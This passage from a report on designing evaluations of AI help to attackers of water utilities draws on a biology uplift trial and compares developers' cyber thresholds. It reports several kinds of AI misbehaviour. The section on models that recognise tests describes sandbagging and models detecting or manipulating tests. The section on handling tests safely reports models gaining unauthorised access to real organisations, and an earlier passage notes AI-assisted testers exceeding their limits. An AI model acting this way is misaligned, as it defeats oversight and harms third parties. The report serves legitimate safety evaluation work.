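Attackers and defenders can use the same models but benefit from them at different rates. AISI had engineers and security specialists who could act on what the models found, and it owned the system they were repairing. A town with one operator might receive an equally good list of problems and have nobody to work through it. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that attackers will remain faster while defence depends on annual budgets and slow legislation.

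Repairs to a water system also carry risks. Updating a controller may mean stopping the pump it runs, and an AI agent that changes settings without permission is just as unwelcome when a defender deploys it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, most testers who used AI exceeded their limits even though they were trying to stay within them. Wieczorek describes the remaining difficulties as human problems of trust, accountability and responsibility, since someone has to decide whether to interrupt a working plant to fix a weakness that an attacker may never find.

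An attacker has to get through every stage, so a utility can defeat the attack at any one of them. Disconnecting a controller or keeping a pump that works by hand is as useful against an attacker with the newest AI model as against one with a printed manual. Neither measure covers every route into a utility, and both only help if contractors leave them in place.

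## How to design evaluations of infrastructure misuse

Researchers who run the first trial comparing people with and without AI on industrial control systems can borrow a good deal from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

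The main measure of success was finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. But so few people finished in either group that the result doesn't rule out an effect of AI.

### The attacker

A test result applies only to the kind of attacker the test imitates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and to identify where AI would help most. For a water utility, the attacker might be a teenager with no technical background, a criminal who already breaks into office networks or a government team with its own engineers.

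Hong and colleagues tested novices, 81 per cent of whom were undergraduates. A water trial that tested only novices might find no uplift from a model that would help an experienced criminal a lot. Penetration testers who have never worked at a water plant would be a better stand-in for criminals skilled in IT, who probably stand to gain the most new ability, but the testers' results would be poor evidence of how much a model helps teenagers.

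The attacker's time and money also matter. An eight-hour limit may suit an amateur, but it is far too short for a state group that can spend months inside a network. Evaluators working under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks, try to give a model the extra software and computing power that people are likely to use with it. This is sensible, but evaluators have to guess what attackers will build.

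### The outcome

Two biology studies from February 2026 suggest that the measured benefit of AI depends on which outcome an evaluation uses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code at a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did laboratory work by hand, and AI made no significant difference. The studies differed in other ways, so the choice of outcome may not explain the whole gap. But Hong and colleagues warn that knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

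A quiz about pumps would be a weak test of whether AI helps people attack water systems. A contest to take over a programmable logic controller (PLC) would be better, but human intruders have done that many times without AI. The main outcome should be an effect that residents would notice, such as a simulated district still having no water several hours after operators start to respond. Researchers can report loss of control over equipment separately.

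Researchers also need to choose the main outcome before they see any results, as Hong and colleagues did by registering theirs publicly. Among participants who attended nearly every session, about 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. A less careful team could have reported that as the main result. If AI has no effect on any of five independent outcomes, and researchers test each at the usual 5 per cent level, they still have a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

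### The comparison group

In the biology trial, both groups could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but only one group could also use AI models. For the other group, the organisers blocked all the AI tools they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so if the comparison group had had no internet, the researchers would have credited AI with what people learned from videos. A water trial should also give both groups equipment manuals and publicly available attack software.

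Whether the comparison group may use an older AI model depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if people could not already cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. Both baselines suit evaluations of how much AI as a whole has changed the danger.

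A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much more it would help attackers than the models they can already download. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed without AI, 20 per cent with an open-weight model and 25 per cent with the new model. The new model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points compared with no AI, but releasing it would add only 5 points to what attackers can already achieve with the open-weight model. A trial with three groups could measure both effects, though it would need about 1,100 people per group to detect the smaller one reliably.

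### The plant and its operators

The simulated plant needs tanks that fill and drain at realistic speeds, and gauges that work independently of the computers. Most importantly, it needs human operators, whom the main cyber ranges leave out, because a test without them can't show whether a pump stopped by an attack would stay off.

Operators who know that an attack is coming can also make a test unrealistic, because they will watch the screen constantly and suspect every alarm. They should work normal shifts with ordinary faults, and most shifts should include no attack. Scripted operators would be cheaper, but an AI agent that attempts the same test many times might learn to exploit the script.

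One simulated plant can't represent all 49,500 American water systems, so a trial could include both a town whose only operator is an hour's drive from the pump and a city with a staffed control room. Researchers can record how long an attack keeps the pump off instead of simulating a separate plant for every size of water tank. A three-hour stoppage, for example, would cut off a town that has only a small pressure tank but not one with eight hours of stored water.

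An evaluation's starting point also limits what it can measure. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so they could not tell whether a participant could manage the whole project alone. A water test that starts inside the utility's network similarly leaves out getting into it. To estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, evaluators have to multiply the test's success rate by the chance of getting into the network.

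### Partial progress

Very few people finished the core biology tasks, so Hong and colleagues also broke the work into steps, which revealed a difference that a count of finishers would have missed. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

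Step counts can mislead readers who treat them as a share of the harm. An agent that completes six of seven steps may have caused no harm, because the last step may be the only one that affects the water. Evaluators should report how many attempts reached each stage, not just the average number of steps completed.

Success rates at a later stage can be misleading if they count only the people who reached it. Suppose 13 of 20 people with AI get deep into a network, but only 3 of 20 without it do. Those three are probably among the most skilled people in the trial, while the 13 may include several who got there only because AI helped them. If all three then stop a pump and only six of the 13 do, AI seems to make people worse at stopping pumps. Random assignment made the full groups of 20 comparable, but not the people who reached the later stage.

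Researchers can measure help at the later stage fairly by running a second trial in which everyone starts at that stage. The biology trial had a related problem, because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus.

### Safeguards on or off

Readers can misjudge a score if they don't know whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were on, a low score may mean only that the model refused, and it could still be dangerous if someone stole it. A high score with safeguards off may greatly overstate what a member of the public could do.

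Some settings fall in between. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who pass a check, alongside public models that block most cyber work. An attacker who took over one of those professionals' accounts would face fewer blocks than a public user. Some of the scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra also reflect the access it gives approved defenders, not the public version.

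Ideally, evaluators would run the same tasks at each level of access. The difference between the scores would show how much protection the safeguards provide. For an open-weight model, the score without safeguards is usually the relevant one.

Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so their result can't be dismissed by saying that the models refused too often, although a model's training may also cause some refusals.

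### How many attempts and how many people

By the calculation used earlier for injuries, a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten failures are weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if an attacker can keep trying. Ruling out a success rate above 5 per cent takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out one above 1 per cent takes 299.

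Running an AI agent hundreds of times is affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on AISI's hardest range had a median cost of $168, and at that price 299 runs would cost about $50,000. But 299 failures at one simulated plant would be evidence about that plant, so ten attempts at each of 30 different plants would be more informative about utilities in general.

Trials with people cost far more. For a comparison of two equal groups, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

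$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the success rate without AI and $p_2$ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17 |
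| 10% | 25% | 97 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

The last row is the most worrying for water systems. Doubling a small risk could matter a great deal, but detecting it would take more than 4,600 people, and no one is likely to recruit that many. Researchers will have to study such rare outcomes indirectly, by measuring each stage of an attack separately.

Hong and colleagues calculated a sample size beforehand. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, so about 75 people per group would have given 90 per cent power. Specialists and skilled forecasters expected lower rates of 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were lower still, and the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it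 by 2.6.

If 6.6 per cent of the comparison group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 320 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A large enough pilot can reveal such a low success rate before the full trial begins. Pilot tests and expert advice had suggested that the biology tasks would be easier than they were.

Many earlier studies were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists one Anthropic trial with 30 experts and another with eight participants. Neither found significant uplift, but a trial with eight people could miss almost any effect that wasn't very large.

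### What carries over from the biology trial

Much of the biology trial's procedure would work for water with little change. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before learning their group, so the groups differed in access to AI but not in training. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. If they had excluded these people, and access to AI had led more struggling participants to stay, the AI group could have looked worse because more of its weak members remained.

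The result doesn't apply to cyberattacks. Growing cells takes practised manual work that a chatbot can't do, but most of a cyberattack happens at a keyboard, where an AI agent can do the work itself. In one trial, people with chatbots mostly failed the harder of RAND's hacking challenges, but within months AI agents solved the challenges. AI may therefore help much more with a cyberattack than with laboratory work, at least until the attack reaches the physical plant.

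A water trial also differs from one that uses cells because operators respond to attacks, so their skill affects the result as much as the attackers' does. If the same five operators defend against all 194 participants, the trial has a sample of only five defenders.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case. Someone who cites it as evidence that AI doesn't help people attack infrastructure is applying it to a different subject and overlooking more than a year of AI progress.

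### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in a real attack. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for performance in a safety test that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. Its framework tells staff either to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for catastrophic risks, warns that AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its analysis that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

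An evaluation could underestimate a model's abilities if the model holds them back. It could also underestimate the model's safeguards if the model concludes that the plant is fictional and agrees to an attack it would refuse against a real town.

To check whether a model's score depends on how realistic a simulated plant looks, evaluators can give it the same task in an obviously artificial plant and in a realistic one. A difference in scores would show that it does, but equal scores would not prove that the model had failed to identify the realistic plant as a simulation. Adding plausible maintenance records and a few irrelevant faults would make the simulation harder to identify as one, and would also better test the attacker's understanding.

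### Results that date within months

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that another OpenAI model scored 76 per cent that November. Human trials can't keep up with improvement this fast. The biology trial's results appeared six months after it finished on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues had to add two new models during the trial as developers released them.

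It would be sensible for researchers to run cheap agent tests on every major model and repeat the human trial only when those tests show a large jump. They should report the model's name and the test date with every result. They can reuse the same plant and instructions, but should be wary of reusing an old comparison group, because people recruited a year later may have better skills and search tools.

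Tests also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on one test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have encountered the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Evaluators probably need some fixed tasks to make it easier to compare models over time and some new ones to guard against memorised answers.

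### Who should run the tests

Developers have the earliest access to a model and can switch off its safeguards. But they lose money if an evaluation result delays a release, and outsiders can't easily see how they organise their testing. For example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses its models' most serious risks, while OpenAI insisted that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

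Government institutes have less reason than developers to want a model to score well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that test models before release. But an institute that depends on developers for early access may hesitate to offend them, unless the law guarantees that access.

National laboratories have the engineers and test facilities needed for a realistic test plant, and one already has a detailed simulation of water treatment. Utilities know how operators respond to alarms at night, but organisers would have to pay for cover for any operator who took part. No test should involve the controls of a working plant.

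It is probably best for several organisations to share the work. A national laboratory could host the plant, a government institute could set and score the tasks, and paid operators from utilities of different sizes could defend it. Developers would supply the models and see the results before publication, but could not block it. Anthropic (2026) says its new programme for defending infrastructure will send engineers and models to organisations that protect operational technology. The programme might help design the evaluations, but it should not also grade Anthropic's models.

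One way to handle funders is to let them advise on the design without giving them authority over it, as the biology trial did. The Frontier Model Forum and another funder each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. This arrangement is better than letting an industry body run the trial, though some readers will still prefer a trial that developers didn't help fund.

### Handling tests safely

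Realistic tests are dangerous because leaked tasks could teach people how to attack a plant, and an agent that escaped from the simulation could reach real equipment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security tests, and OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during another test. Evaluators therefore need to check a simulation's isolation before every test, monitor it throughout and be able to stop the test at once.

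The simulated water plant should have no connection to the internet or to any utility. It should also be fictional, because a faithful copy of a real town's network would help anyone who stole it plan an attack on that town. Staff who can see the tasks should go through background checks. Records of successful attacks need as much protection as the tasks. If a test reveals an unknown weakness in commercial equipment, the evaluators should tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to fix the problem.

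Evaluators can publish the attacker's skills and budget, the definition of success, the number of attempts, the safeguards in force and the scores at each stage. These details are enough for readers to judge a result, and none of them would help a real attacker much. The tasks, the solutions and the models' detailed transcripts should remain private, which also prevents developers from training on the tasks by accident.

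Secrecy makes errors in a test harder to find, so a second institute with vetted staff could hold a full copy and repeat part of it. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publication before approving it. A board for a water trial should also include someone who has run a small water plant.

### Where developers set their cyber thresholds

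AI companies use evaluations partly to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The largest three American developers set very different thresholds for cyberattacks.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | April 2025, under revision | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Cyber threshold | Two levels, High and Critical | One level | None |
| What the model must be able to do | High: automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or remove other limits on their scale. Critical: find and use unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out novel attacks, without human help | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Not defined |
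| What crossing it triggers | High: safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A detailed argument that release is safe, an internal review and a recommended level of security against theft | No automatic step |

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level. It was the first time the company had faced this question. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety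 overview* (2026).

Google's rules include "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches one, staff examine it more closely and plan a response. Google may also consider what other companies' models can do. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk.

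Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but its public models block most cyber work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed a model in November to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Without a threshold, however, outsiders can't predict what result would lead to another delay, or tell whether the company has ignored such a result.

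None of these thresholds is designed around a town's water supply. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that shut off Braham's water for a month would fall far short of that. A model could still cross a threshold through general hacking ability, and OpenAI says its safeguards also cover smaller harms. But a model could make attacks on small towns much easier without crossing any of the thresholds or triggering the formal steps tied to them.

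### Objections and replies

Critics say the companies' standards are too vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague" because it's unclear how much assurance would be enough. Anthropic says of its own policy that AI is changing too quickly to specify the decisive tests in advance. That is a fair reason not to name a particular test, which can be out of date within months, but a weaker reason not to state how many attempts a company will run or how low the success rate has to be.

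Another complaint is that companies judge themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes some of Google's changes but objects that the rules still rely on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic has promised to work towards regular outside reviews of its risk reports. The reviewers would have no financial interest in the company and could publish their disagreements. For now, Anthropic guarantees a full review only when a model passes its threshold for automating AI research and the public report also leaves out important information, though a trust that helps govern the company can request one too.

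Companies can also change their own rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, whereas the 2026 rewrite separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI was likewise rewriting its framework in the same month that Astra approached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That has some force, but it's an argument for rules that bind every developer, and it does little to reassure a utility that has no say in what developers decide.

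Another objection is that the money would do more good at the utilities themselves. If each of the 194 penetration testers in a trial costs $1,500 for a day, the same $291,000 would pay two travelling security experts for almost a year, and they could visit nearly 200 small systems. For those towns, the visits are clearly the better purchase. But the visits wouldn't help a developer decide whether to release a model, or a government decide whether to restrict one, and those decisions affect every utility the experts never reach.
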